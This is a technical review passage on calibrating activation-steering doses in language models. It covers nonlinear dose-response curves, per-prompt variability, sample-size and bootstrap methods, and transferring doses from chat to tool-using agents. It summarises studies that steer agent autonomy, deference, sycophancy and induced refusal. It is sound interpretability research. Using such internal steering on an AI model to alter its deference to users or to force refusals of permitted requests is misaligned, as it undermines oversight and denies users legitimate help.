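*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) measured a model's actions instead of rating its text. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It worked as an agent for up to five turns and could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap built steering vectors for autonomy, tool-use eagerness, deference, persistence and risk calibration, and ran 50 scenarios under 36 conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. One condition was unsteered, and the others varied the vector, the dose and whether steering applied to the prompt, the generated text or both.

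The table gives averages per scenario for three of the vectors, applied to both the prompt and the generated text.

| Vector | Dose | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Scenarios with no tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy | 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
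| Tool use | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use | 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Tool use | 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |
| Deference | 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 58% |
| Deference | 2 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 46% |
| Deference | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

As the dose of the autonomy vector increased, the agent went from asking questions to searching and running code, then stopped using tools at a dose of 5. The deference vector produced a similar rise and collapse at lower doses. Its name is misleading because it made the agent less likely to ask the user anything, which was Yap's measure of deference.

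Tool use is harder to classify. The vector first made it worse, as the share of scenarios without any tool call rose from 38 to 58 percent at a dose of 2. At a dose of 3 the share fell to 26 percent and the agent behaved quite differently, with web searches making up 88 percent of its tool calls. Yap calls this a phase transition. With 50 scenarios per condition, the standard error of the difference between two shares is about 10 percentage points, so the evidence for the initial worsening is only borderline. The improvement between doses 2 and 3 is much clearer.

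The average number of tool calls other than questions rose at every step, from 0.30 to 4.00. Yap's plot of the results nevertheless shows a reversal, because it uses Cohen's d, the difference from the baseline divided by the spread between scenarios. At a dose of 3, the spread was so large that d fell from 0.63 to 0.39 even though the average more than doubled. A researcher calibrating to a number of tool calls should therefore plot that number rather than d.

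The vectors for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed behaviour. The agent asked fewer questions, but Yap found no dose at which it reliably took other actions instead. This was hard to foresee because the risk-calibration vector came from the same layer as the tool-use vector, and the linear predictors behind the two had almost the same accuracy (R² of 0.795 and 0.792).

A badly chosen measure can make this kind of suppression look like success. Yap's simplest measure of autonomy is whether the agent completes a scenario without asking a question, and an agent that does nothing passes every time. At a dose of 2, the persistence and risk-calibration vectors scored higher on this measure than the autonomy vector (d = 1.29 against 0.94). With the autonomy vector, the curve for questions levels off at zero, which looks like a stable plateau unless the researcher also checks whether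 the agent is still using its tools.

A curve can also be flat from the start. When Yap applied the autonomy vector only to the generated text, doses of 1 and 2 had no detectable effect. Yap's explanation is that processing the prompt determines whether the model asks or acts. A calibration for one placement of the vector therefore does not carry over to another.

### Nearly straight lines in narrow windows

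Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found much simpler curves. They built vectors for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a judge rated the steered answers on all 67. For each vector they first looked for the widest range of doses, or window, in which every sampled answer stayed within a limit on repetition and a 20 percent limit on the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable the unsteered model finds the text.

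Ong and colleagues stated doses as relative strengths. The limits of the dose windows ranged from ±0.008 to ±0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, from ±0.02 to ±0.1 in Gemma-3-12B and from ±0.3 to ±0.8 in Qwen. Using the same dose for all vectors would push some of them too far, as happened with three behaviours in Gemma-3-4B. These were steered at 0.02 before a later sweep put their limit at 0.008.

Within each window, Ong and colleagues tested five evenly spaced doses on up to 96 prompts, with four answers per prompt at each dose, and fitted a straight line for each prompt. They then tested whether the averages at the five doses strayed further from the line than the scatter among repeated answers could explain. The test rejected a straight line for 12 to 23 percent of prompts, depending on the model, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Adding a quadratic term typically explained only another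 6 to 7.5 percent of the variance, and they conclude that the curvature is real but small.

This is good evidence against large bends inside the windows, but weaker evidence that the curves are straight, because twenty answers per prompt are too few to detect a mild bend. The test also covered only side effects, such as how steering towards thoroughness changes the expression of uncertainty, and not how each vector affects the behaviour it targets.

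Differences in dose range probably explain most of the disagreement with the other studies. Ong and colleagues stopped where the text began to degenerate, while Yap and Bas and Novak kept increasing the dose until it collapsed. In the three-token example, a 20 percent limit on perplexity would end the range at a dose of about 0.43. Between −0.43 and 0.43, the probability of "happy" rises from 0.19 to 0.34 and stays within 0.01 of a straight line, so measurements in that range would give no sign of the peak at a dose of 1.5.

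The studies also differ in other ways, so the range may not be the whole explanation. Yap counted an agent's actions, and tool calls may respond more abruptly than ratings of text. Yap also derived the vectors from trained predictors instead of averaged differences. A direct test would extend Ong and colleagues' sweeps beyond the windows, using the same vectors.

### Choosing a dose on a curve that turns

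A sweep has to extend far enough to show where the output breaks down, with closely spaced doses below that point. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* suggests first finding the largest dose before the output clearly degenerates, then maximising the concept below that dose while keeping the extra loss within a limit. For calibration, the second step becomes a search for the dose that produces the target level. In Yap's autonomy sweep, the agent still worked at a dose of 3 but not at 5, and no doses in between were tested, so the upper limit of the usable range is uncertain.

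If the curve peaks, two doses reach most targets below the peak. Suppose the target for Yap's agent is an average of one tool call per scenario, not counting questions. Linear interpolation gives a dose of about 1.1 before the peak and about 4.0 after it. The agent would behave very differently at these two doses, because past the peak a growing share of scenarios has no tool calls at all. Taking the smallest dose that reaches the target, as Jin and colleagues do, also keeps the agent further from the collapse.

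The interval-halving search of Fan and colleagues can miss the target on such a curve. If the search started from doses of 0 and 5, the average number of tool calls would be 0.30 and 0. Both are below the target of 1, so the two doses do not bracket it, and it would appear to be out of reach.

Isotonic regression can fail in the same way. Suppose a researcher measures "happy" at doses of 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4:

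| Dose | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Isotonic fit | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The low value at dose 4 lowers the fit at every other dose except the first. The fit never exceeds 0.35, so a target of 0.42 appears unreachable, although a dose of 1 achieves it exactly. For a target of 0.35, the fit gives a dose of 1, which overshoots. This example has no noise, so collecting more answers at the same doses would not help.

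Before fitting a curve, researchers should check whether each drop is larger than the sampling error. In Yap's autonomy results, the average number of other tool calls fell from 2.10 at dose 2 to 1.92 at dose 3. The standard error at dose 2 is about 0.3, so this drop may well be noise, and pooling the two values is reasonable. The fall to zero at dose 5 is clearly real. When newly sampled answers confirm a drop, it is safest to fit only the doses up to the peak.

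### Scaling activations instead of adding a vector

Another approach is to look for an intervention whose curve does not turn. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tried this by multiplying parts of the activation instead of adding a fixed vector. They recorded the activation differences between 200 pairs of sycophantic and honest prompts, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 100 or 150 directions in which the differences vary most. During generation, they subtract the mean difference μ from each activation and split the rest into a part s along these directions and a remainder r. The new activation is

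h′ = μ + β²s + βr

Setting β = 1 changes nothing. Larger values should make the model more honest and smaller values more sycophantic, but the formula does not guarantee this because it scales whatever is already there without pushing towards either side. Chen and colleagues therefore present the direction of the effect as an observation.

Chen and colleagues tested six values of β from 0.5 to 1.8 on three models and three datasets of multiple-choice questions. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when honesty rises at every step, averaged 0.92 over the nine combinations, compared with −0.12 for contrastive activation addition. Their method therefore brings the curves much closer to monotonic, but not strictly so. With six values of β, swapping two neighbouring honesty scores is enough to lower a perfect correlation to 0.94, and they acknowledge that local reversals occur.

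The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage over added vectors, because the curves for added vectors covered a very wide range of coefficients. In Gemma-2-9B, honesty on one dataset was 75 percent without steering and 74.1 percent at a coefficient of 120, then 0.9 percent at 180, where most answers were neither honest nor sycophantic. On mathematics questions, coefficients of 180 and −180 both gave 45.7 percent, compared with 24.3 percent without steering. A narrower range might have produced curves closer to monotonic for Gemma. In Qwen, the added vector hardly changed the answers on one dataset, and the rank correlation of an almost flat curve is mostly noise.

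The result also depends heavily on the exponents. Replacing β² with β^1.5 lowered the average correlation from 0.92 to 0.32, and replacing it with β^2.5 lowered it to 0.14. Because the optimum is so sharp, the exponents may partly fit these particular models and datasets. Removing the remainder r from the formula appeared to reduce sycophancy the most of all the variants, by 35.8 percentage points. But much of this reduction came from models collapsing, since at β = 1.8 some gave almost no honest answers either.

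Chen and colleagues also applied the method to free-form answers on two further datasets, using the same directions found from multiple-choice prompts. The average correlation over six combinations of model and dataset was 0.94, and the lowest was 0.77. Each combination used only 30 examples. The honesty rates exclude answers that the judge marked as unclear, so you cannot tell from them whether strong scaling made more answers unclear.

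## How differently individual prompts respond to the same dose

A response curve is an average over prompts, and individual prompts can respond quite differently to the same dose. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed this by measuring a separate curve for every prompt. On some prompts, steering towards a trait made the model less likely to show it. For several traits, this happened on almost half the prompts.

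### A slope for every prompt

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait or belief. They built an averaged-difference vector from 40 percent of each dataset, used another 10 percent to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and the steering coefficients ran from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. At each of these seven doses they recorded the logit difference between the two answers:

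m = logit(answer that shows the trait) − logit(other answer)

If the model gives all its probability to these two answers, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is 50 percent when m is 0 and 88 percent when m is 2. Tan and colleagues preferred m to the probability because it should change more nearly in proportion to the dose. They defined steerability as the slope of the best-fit straight line for m at the seven doses, and calculated it for whole datasets and for single prompts.

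The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and each dataset contained some negative ones. For traits that were easy to steer, such as accepting a neutral change of goals, most slopes clustered around a single value. For traits that were hard to steer, such as myopia (preferring a small reward now over a larger one later), the slopes often formed two clusters, and in some datasets one cluster was negative.

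A vector unrelated to the trait would also move about half of the prompts the wrong way, since chance would decide the sign of each slope. But those slopes would be scattered around zero. Two clusters, one on each side of the median, suggest that the vector has a real effect that differs between two kinds of prompt.

Prompts also differ in where they start. If m₀ is the logit difference without steering and s is the slope, the two answers become equally likely at a dose of

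α = −m₀ / s

With a slope of 2, a prompt that starts at −2 reaches 0 at a dose of 1, and one that starts at −6 reaches 0 at a dose of 3. With a negative slope, a prompt that starts at −2 does not reach 0 at any positive dose.

### Answer position and Yes/No wording

Part of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that A and B stood for the trait equally often, as did Yes and No, which should have kept the vector from favouring one letter or word. The slopes still depended on which letter or word stood for the trait. In the dataset on neutral changes of goals, steering worked better when the trait was answer B, and in a dataset on self-awareness it worked better when the trait was answer A. In many datasets, steering was also easier towards Yes than towards No.

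This differs from language models' familiar tendency to favour one option. A constant preference for A would shift m by the same amount at every dose without changing the slope, so correcting for that preference does not remove the problem. Letter and wording explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

The mix of question formats in the calibration set affects the chosen dose. If most calibration questions have Yes as the trait answer, the dose will probably be too low for questions where the trait answer is No. Balancing the formats corrects the average, but one group can still end up above the target and the other below it.

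### Agreement among the example pairs

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vector. For each of 36 of these datasets, Braun built a vector for the same Llama 2 model from 250 pairs and tested it at a coefficient of 1 on 500 other prompts. About a third of all test prompts moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

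Braun compared seven formats for the training prompts, some with added instructions or worked examples. With every format, steering shifted behaviour in the wrong direction on 29 to 43 percent of prompts overall. Vectors trained for the same trait with different formats often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The traits that were easy to steer were mostly the same across formats, but the individual prompts that responded varied much more. A set of prompts that responds well to one vector may respond badly to another vector for the same trait.

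The alignment between individual pairs' activation differences did predict reliability. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it approximates each of them well when they point in similar directions. When they point in different directions, they partly cancel and leave a short vector that matches few of the prompts. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. A coefficient of 1 therefore also gives a smaller push for traits that are harder to steer.

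Braun's other predictor is the discriminability index d′, which measures how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((var⁺ + var⁻)/2)

The means and variances in d′ are calculated from the positions of activations along the vector, separately for activations with and without the trait. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer prompts that steering pushed the wrong way. Braun acknowledges that these are correlations. Good separation and reliable steering may both arise because the model represents the trait along a single direction.

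The relationship also holds in newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets. The squared length of the steering vector, divided by the total variance within the two groups, had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which leaves about 42 percent of the variance in steerability unexplained. Their measure of steerability is also an average over prompts, so researchers can use the ratio to spot an unreliable trait before they run a sweep, but not to identify the prompts that will go wrong.

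Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried to judge from activations whether individual answers showed a trait. They steered three models, ran each model again over its own answer without steering, and checked whether the activation was closer to examples with the trait or to those without it. On multiple-choice questions, this measure correlated with the actual answers at 0.92 to 1.00 for myopia, corrigibility and hallucination, but only at −0.07 to 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, where d′ was low. In free text, the results varied so much between traits and models that they consider the method unreliable there, so researchers calibrating free-text answers still have to score them prompt by prompt.

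Steering can fail for different reasons on different prompts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts the prompts on which it fails into four groups by their activations. The largest group, called "wrong direction", accounts for 30 to 90 percent of failures, depending on the family of concepts. The name means that the activation lies on the wrong side before steering, not that steering pushes the behaviour the wrong way. According to the paper, the model does not represent the concept at all for these prompts, in which case a larger dose would be unlikely to help.

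### Evidence for all-or-nothing responses

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mind the Performance Gap* that steering usually either succeeds entirely or fails completely. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's internal features. They combined 14 requests with 171 exam questions on an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and had GPT-4o-mini judge how well each answer met the request. The scores clustered at 1 (no effect) and 5 (complete effect), with few of the middling scores that a prompt should get at some dose if it responds gradually.

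The clusters are weak evidence for that conclusion. The plotted scores pool all 14 requests, which start from very different levels. Unsteered answers scored 4.9 for professionalism and 1.0 for humour, so pooling produces clusters at both ends even without steering. The pattern also appears with every method compared. Each request had only one steering setting, so the experiment cannot show how a prompt's score moves from 1 to 5.

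A much larger experiment suggests that the response to a dose depends on the concept being steered. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at up to 45 strengths. For some concepts, a small increase in dose took the answers from no effect to incoherence. For others, the change was gradual and left a wide range of usable doses. Prompts also made a difference, but a smaller one than concepts. The judge classed each of the 1.4 million answers only as too weak, successful or too strong, so these results do not show how strongly a successful answer expressed the concept.

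### Different prompts with the same average

Suppose ten prompts each score 0 until the dose reaches a certain value, and 100 from then on. The first switches at a dose of 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 10. At the whole-number doses, the average score is 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, which is a perfectly straight line. Ten other prompts that each rise steadily by 10 points per unit of dose give exactly the same line. For a target of 50, calibration picks a dose of 5 in both cases:

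| At a dose of 5 | Prompts that switch | Prompts that rise steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation between prompts | 50 | 0 |
| Prompts within 10 points of the target | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Checking held-out prompts would not reveal the difference, because new prompts of either kind would also average about 50. But the difference would matter in a study of how moderate sycophancy affects readers. With the switching prompts, half the readers would see complete flattery and the other half would see none.

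This kind of switching can occur without any abrupt change inside the model. Suppose the logit differences for ten multiple-choice prompts start at −1, −2 and so on down to −10, and each rises by 1 per unit of dose. A model that always gives the more likely answer then switches on the first prompt at a dose of 1 and on the last at a dose of 10, even though every logit difference changes linearly.

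An average can also rise while some prompts get worse. If seven prompts gain 20 points and three lose 10, the average rises by 11. Besides the average, researchers should therefore report the standard deviation across prompts, the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, and the share that ended within a stated distance of the target.

Measuring these figures on free text requires several answers to each prompt. A prompt that averages 50 may give ten moderate answers, or five extreme answers and five that show none of the behaviour, and a single answer cannot distinguish the two. Sampling noise also inflates the share of wrong-way prompts, because a prompt that steering doesn't affect still has roughly an even chance of averaging a lower score with steering than without. Counting only drops larger than the scatter among repeated answers is safer. Tan and colleagues and Braun avoided sampling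 noise by reading the logits directly, though they counted very small drops the same as large ones.

### How many prompts a calibration needs

The precision of an average score depends much more on the number of prompts than on the number of answers to each. With n prompts and k answers per prompt, the standard error is

SE = √((B² + W²/k) / n)

where B is the standard deviation between prompts and W is the standard deviation between answers to the same prompt. Suppose B is 30 points and W is 20. Ten prompts with ten answers each give a standard error of 9.7 points. One hundred prompts with one answer each cost the same number of answers and give 3.6. Even unlimited answers to ten prompts would only bring the standard error down to 9.5.

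To measure the average to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence, a researcher would need about 145 prompts with ten answers each, or 170 with two. Two answers per prompt is a good compromise, because it allows an estimate of W and takes 340 answers in total instead of 1,450. The values of B and W used here are illustrative, but a small pilot run can provide real ones.

Testing on held-out prompts adds the same uncertainty again. If B is only 17 points, the mean scores of two random sets of ten prompts differ by about 6 points on average at the same dose, even when each prompt's own score is known exactly. The targeting errors Jin and colleagues report for Llama and Qwen are about that size, so differences between their ten calibration questions and ten test questions could account for much of them.

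Estimating the share of prompts that move the wrong way takes even more prompts. If three of ten prompts do, a 95 percent interval for the true share runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Hundia and colleagues used 50 test prompts for multiple choice and 32 for free text. For a share of one half, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 prompts, 9 with 32, and 2 with the 500 that Braun used.

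Braun built steering vectors from subsets of different sizes, drawn from 500 prompt pairs, and compared them with the vector built from all 500. With 150 pairs, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.95 for most datasets. Agreement would be somewhat lower with fresh data, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. A stable vector can still be unreliable, since adding pairs does not make the differences within individual pairs agree with one another.

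A bootstrap has to redraw whole prompts, not individual answers. At a dose of 5, for example, each of the ten switching prompts has ten identical answers, which score 0 for five of the prompts and 100 for the other five. Redrawing individual answers treats them as 100 independent observations and gives a standard error of 5 points. There are only ten independent observations, and redrawing prompts gives a standard error of 15.8 points. Keeping the ten prompts fixed and redrawing the answers within each would give a standard error of zero.

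Each prompt drawn should keep its scores at every dose. Refitting the curve to each redrawn set and finding the dose that reaches the target then gives an interval for that dose. With the ten switching prompts, the first whole-number dose at which the average reaches 50 falls between 2 and 8 in the middle 95 percent of redrawn sets. Reporting only a dose of 5 would hide how uncertain an estimate from ten such prompts is.

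### Setting the dose for each prompt

If one dose doesn't suit every prompt, the obvious remedy is to give each prompt its own. For multiple-choice questions, the dose that brings a prompt to a target logit difference m* is (m* − m₀)/s. The table shows three prompts that all start at −4, with a target of 0.

| Slope | Dose needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| −1 | −4 |

The second prompt may need a dose that ruins the text. The third has to be steered away from the trait to show more of it, and it is doubtful whether that is still the same intervention. The method also requires a response curve for every prompt, which is feasible for an experiment with a fixed list of questions but not for a system that has to answer new ones.

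Fan, Cheng and colleagues predict which strengths will work instead of measuring the whole curve. For each candidate strength, their system generates the first few tokens with steering, runs the unsteered model over the same tokens, and compares the activations. A classifier then estimates the probability that the full answer will succeed, meaning it is coherent and contains the concept. The system writes full answers at the most promising strengths, up to 20 of them, and stops when a judge accepts one. This found a successful answer in about 98 percent as many cases as trying every strength, while generating about 11 percent as many tokens.

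The search also did better than a single strength per concept chosen on training prompts, but that comparison favours the search, which could make up to 20 attempts per prompt while the fixed strength had only one. The search finds doses that work but does not control how strongly the trait shows, since an answer with one emoji and an answer with five could both count as successful.

Other methods calculate the steering strength from the activations, without a judge. According to the review in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), CAST only decides whether to steer a given input, while MERA trains a classifier to separate activations with and without the behaviour and steers in proportion to the distance from its boundary. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces the strength for prompts that already align with the desired behaviour, and turns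 steering off for prompts that are too unlike the example data. Turning it off is a sensible precaution because the vector has not been tested on such prompts, but it leaves them at their unsteered level.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes two more rules. Dynamic Activation Composition compares the model's next-token predictions with and without strong steering, and steers weakly when the difference is small. This makes sense if the difference is small because the text already shows the trait, but a prompt that barely responds to steering also produces a small difference, and it would need a stronger dose to reach a fixed target. The other method, COAST, sets a level by moving every activation to the same cosine similarity with a chosen direction.

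Setting activations to a fixed level may not produce a fixed level of behaviour. Hundia and colleagues found that an activation's position along the steering vector was a poor guide to whether a free-text answer showed the trait. They used a yes-or-no criterion and read the activations without steering, so their result does not directly refute methods that fix the activation level. A proper test would be to give many prompts the same activation level and measure the spread of their trait scores.

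The same objection applies to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), which corrects errors in the activations rather than in a trait score. The paper treats ordinary steering as a controller that reacts only to the current error, and shows that such a controller leaves some error however long it runs. It therefore uses a controller that also responds to past errors and to how fast the error is changing. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) varies the coefficient from token to token to imitate the activations that a written instruction produces, so it reaches whatever level the instruction would have produced.

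*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers robot models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, towards a stated level of behaviour. For height, the target is twice the initial height. At every time step, the controller subtracts the current value from the target and uses the difference to adjust the steering coefficients. This is possible because height can be measured while the robot is moving. To steer sycophancy in the same way, a judge would have to score an unfinished answer every few words, but the judges used for calibration score finished answers.

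## Moving a calibrated dose from chat to a tool-using agent

Calibrating a steering vector takes the least compute in chat, where each test needs only one prompt and one answer. Pinto (2026) swept steering doses in chat and in a tool-using agent to test whether a dose chosen in chat has the same effect in the agent. For vectors that make a model refuse requests, the effect clearly differed in three models. The dose needed for half of the maximum effect was about a fifth higher in the agent than in chat for one model, and more than a third lower for the other two.

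### The same request in two settings

These tests measure refusal. Pinto built a steering vector from the difference in average activations between two contrasting sets of 128 prompts. Adding it makes a model decline requests it would otherwise carry out. Pinto dropped incoherent answers before fitting a curve, so the response at each dose is the share of refusals among the coherent answers.

Pinto gave each model 200 requests, worded identically in a chat setting and an agent setting. In the chat setting, the model answered in a single turn. In the agent setting, it used the ReAct format, in which a model alternates between written thoughts, tool calls and tool results. The tools were dummies that always returned the same results. The models always chose the most likely next token, so sampling added no randomness.

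Besides the agent format, the settings differ in one respect, which is that only the chat prompt includes an instruction encouraging the model to comply. Without that instruction, a model may be easier to push into refusing, which would lower the dose needed in the agent. An earlier test found no clear effect of this difference, but it covered only one model at one dose.

### The logistic curve and its inverse

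Jin and colleagues fitted their response curves without assuming any shape except that they never fall. Pinto instead fitted a four-parameter logistic curve, an S-shape like the one that the simplified theory of steering predicts. Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, describe the version that researchers use most often for drugs, herbicides and toxins. For a curve that rises with the dose x, it is equivalent to

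R(x) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/x)^k)

L is the lower limit, which the response approaches as the dose goes to zero. U is the upper limit, where the curve levels off at high doses. The steepness k determines how quickly the response climbs from L to U. The parameter m is the midpoint dose, called the EC50 in pharmacology. Another version uses the dose itself instead of its logarithm and replaces (m/x)^k with e^(k(m−x)), but m has the same meaning.

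To find the dose for a target level y, set R(x) = y and rearrange:

(m/x)^k = (U − L)/(y − L) − 1 = (U − y)/(y − L)

x = m · ((y − L)/(U − y))^(1/k)

When y is halfway between the limits, at (L + U)/2, y − L equals U − y, so the fraction is 1 and the formula returns x = m. The halfway level may not be 50 percent. If the refusal rate runs from 0 to 80 percent, the midpoint dose m produces a refusal rate of 40 percent.

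The formula works only for targets between L and U, and doses rise quickly near the upper limit. With limits of 0 and 80, a midpoint of 10 and a steepness of 4, a target of 60 needs a dose of 13.2, a target of 76 needs 20.9, and a target of 79 needs 29.8. A small error in the estimated upper limit therefore causes a large error in the dose for a high target. The software that Ritz and colleagues describe left this error out of its standard errors for such doses. A bootstrap that redraws the prompts and refits the whole curve each time, like the one for single prompts, accounts for the error.

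### Midpoints in chat and agent

The table gives the midpoint doses for the three models in which the dose needed to induce refusal clearly shifted. The Gemma doses are approximate, worked out from the ratio and a reported shift of 886 units.

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent divided by chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.62 |
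| Gemma-3-12B | about 2,300 | about 1,400 | 0.62 |

The shift was 1.01 units in Llama (interval 0.78 to 1.27) and −12.4 units in Qwen (interval −13.7 to −10.9). Gemma's shift was about 70 times as large as Qwen's in raw units, but in both models the agent needed 62 percent of the chat dose. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear shift (−0.24, interval −1.30 to 0.82).

If every curve runs from 0 to 100 percent with a steepness of 4, the dose that gave 50 percent refusals in chat would give about 32 percent in the Llama agent and 87 percent in the Qwen and Gemma agents. Steeper curves would make both errors larger.

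Activation size is an obvious possible explanation for the midpoint shifts, because the agent prompts were 3.3 to 5.1 times as long as the chat prompts. If activations were larger in the agent, a fixed coefficient would be weaker relative to them. Pinto argues against this explanation because it would move the midpoint in the same direction in every model, whereas Llama's rose and the others fell. The argument therefore depends heavily on Llama.

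In earlier measurements, Pinto found that the vector's contribution at the last layer was larger in the agent than in chat, by 14 percent for Llama and 32 percent for Qwen. Llama needed a higher dose in the agent even though more of the vector reached the last layer. Engineers therefore can't replace a behavioural test in the agent with a check that the activations look the same as in chat.

### Why a ratio at one dose is misleading

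Very different changes can produce the same ratio of a dose's effect in the agent to its effect in chat. Pinto reported this ratio in the first version of the study but later abandoned it for this reason.

The next table shows an invented example. All the curves start at zero and have a steepness of 4. The numbers in brackets are the ratios of agent to chat.

| Setting | Upper limit | Midpoint | Effect at dose 5 | Effect at dose 10 | Effect at dose 20 |
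|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 40.0 | 75.3 |
| Agent with a lower midpoint | 80 | 8.8 | 7.5 (1.60) | 50.0 (1.25) | 77.1 (1.02) |
| Agent with a higher limit | 100 | 10.0 | 5.9 (1.25) | 50.0 (1.25) | 94.1 (1.25) |
| Agent with both lower | 70 | 8.0 | 9.5 (2.01) | 50.0 (1.25) | 68.3 (0.91) |

The three agents all have a ratio of 1.25 at a dose of 10, but they respond differently when the target is 75. The agent with the lower midpoint needs a dose of 17.3, the agent with the higher limit needs 13.2, and the agent with both a lower midpoint and a lower limit can't reach 75 at any dose. A researcher who tested only a dose of 10 would miss these differences and might conclude that steering is 25 percent stronger in each agent.

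The last agent also shows how the ratio can cross 1. The ratio is above 1 at low doses because the agent's midpoint is lower than chat's, and below 1 at high doses because its upper limit is lower too. The ratio can also cross 1 when the two curves differ in steepness.

Pinto's measurements show the same dependence on dose. In an early run on Qwen2.5-7B, a coefficient of 24 raised refusals by 25.2 percentage points in chat and 92.5 in the agent, a ratio of about 3.7. At a coefficient of 32, the increases were 73.0 and 96.9 points, a ratio of 1.3. Refusals in chat crossed 50 percent at a dose of about 28 in this run, below the later midpoint of 33.0, so the two sets of figures should not be mixed. In Llama, the agent-to-chat ratio was 0.06 at a dose that raised refusals in chat by 22 points, and between 1.0 and 1.08 at higher doses. A test at only the lower dose would have suggested that the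 vector hardly works in a Llama agent.

A full sweep of doses in each setting can separate these possibilities. Pinto compared a sideways shift of the chat curve with a vertical rescaling that used the same number of parameters. The sideways shift fitted better for Llama and both Qwen models, even when Pinto excluded the doses at which the output was no longer trustworthy.

Even so, an engineer can't add Llama's 1.01 units to every dose chosen in chat, because Pinto tested and rejected the hypothesis that the shift is the same a quarter and three quarters of the way up the curve. Multiplying every dose by a fixed factor such as 0.62 could still work, because it moves large doses further than small ones. But Ritz and colleagues note that the ratio of two doses with the same relative effect, which they call the relative potency, usually changes with the level of effect. The ratio of midpoints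 is a reasonable first guess for other targets, but each of those doses still needs testing.

### A false shift in OLMo

Llama needs a higher dose in the agent than in chat, but an apparent shift of the same kind in OLMo-2-7B came from the model breaking down at high doses. OLMo's refusal rate in the agent was 0.995 at a dose of 30 and about zero at 43. Refusals must have become common at or below a dose of 30, but the fit placed the midpoint above the dose at which the refusal rate collapsed.

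Two details of the procedure made the error worse. First, the two curves covered different doses. At a dose of 43, none of the 200 chat answers was coherent, so the software dropped that dose from the chat curve, but it kept the dose in the agent curve because two of the 200 agent answers were coherent. Second, the software could not calculate an uncertainty from only two answers, so it substituted the smallest uncertainty found at any dose. The fit gave more weight to points with lower uncertainty, so these two answers counted as much as the most precise measurement in the sweep.

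Biologists see a milder form of this problem when a drug becomes toxic at high concentrations. In *Study of key residues in MERS-CoV and SARS-CoV-2 main proteases*, the signal in one assay fell after its plateau, which could make the fitted curves unrealistically steep. The researchers fixed the steepness in advance, although the midpoints had generally changed little. This works for a slight decline, but it probably would not have worked for the OLMo fit, where the response fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

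Pinto's first check is that each setting has at least five doses, with the largest at least four times the smallest and some on each side of the midpoint. A midpoint beyond the last usable dose fails this check because there are no usable doses beyond it to confirm the estimate. The check has to use only the doses that remain in the fit, since a dose may be excluded when its answers are incoherent.

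Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector provide another check. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, and refusals caused by disruption are weak evidence of the steering vector's own effect. Pinto therefore ran at least five random vectors at every dose in both settings. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes a similar check for sycophancy, with ten random vectors at each coefficient. It marks a setting as degraded when the rate of sycophantic answers collapses to about one half and the model's preference for them approaches its level under random vectors.

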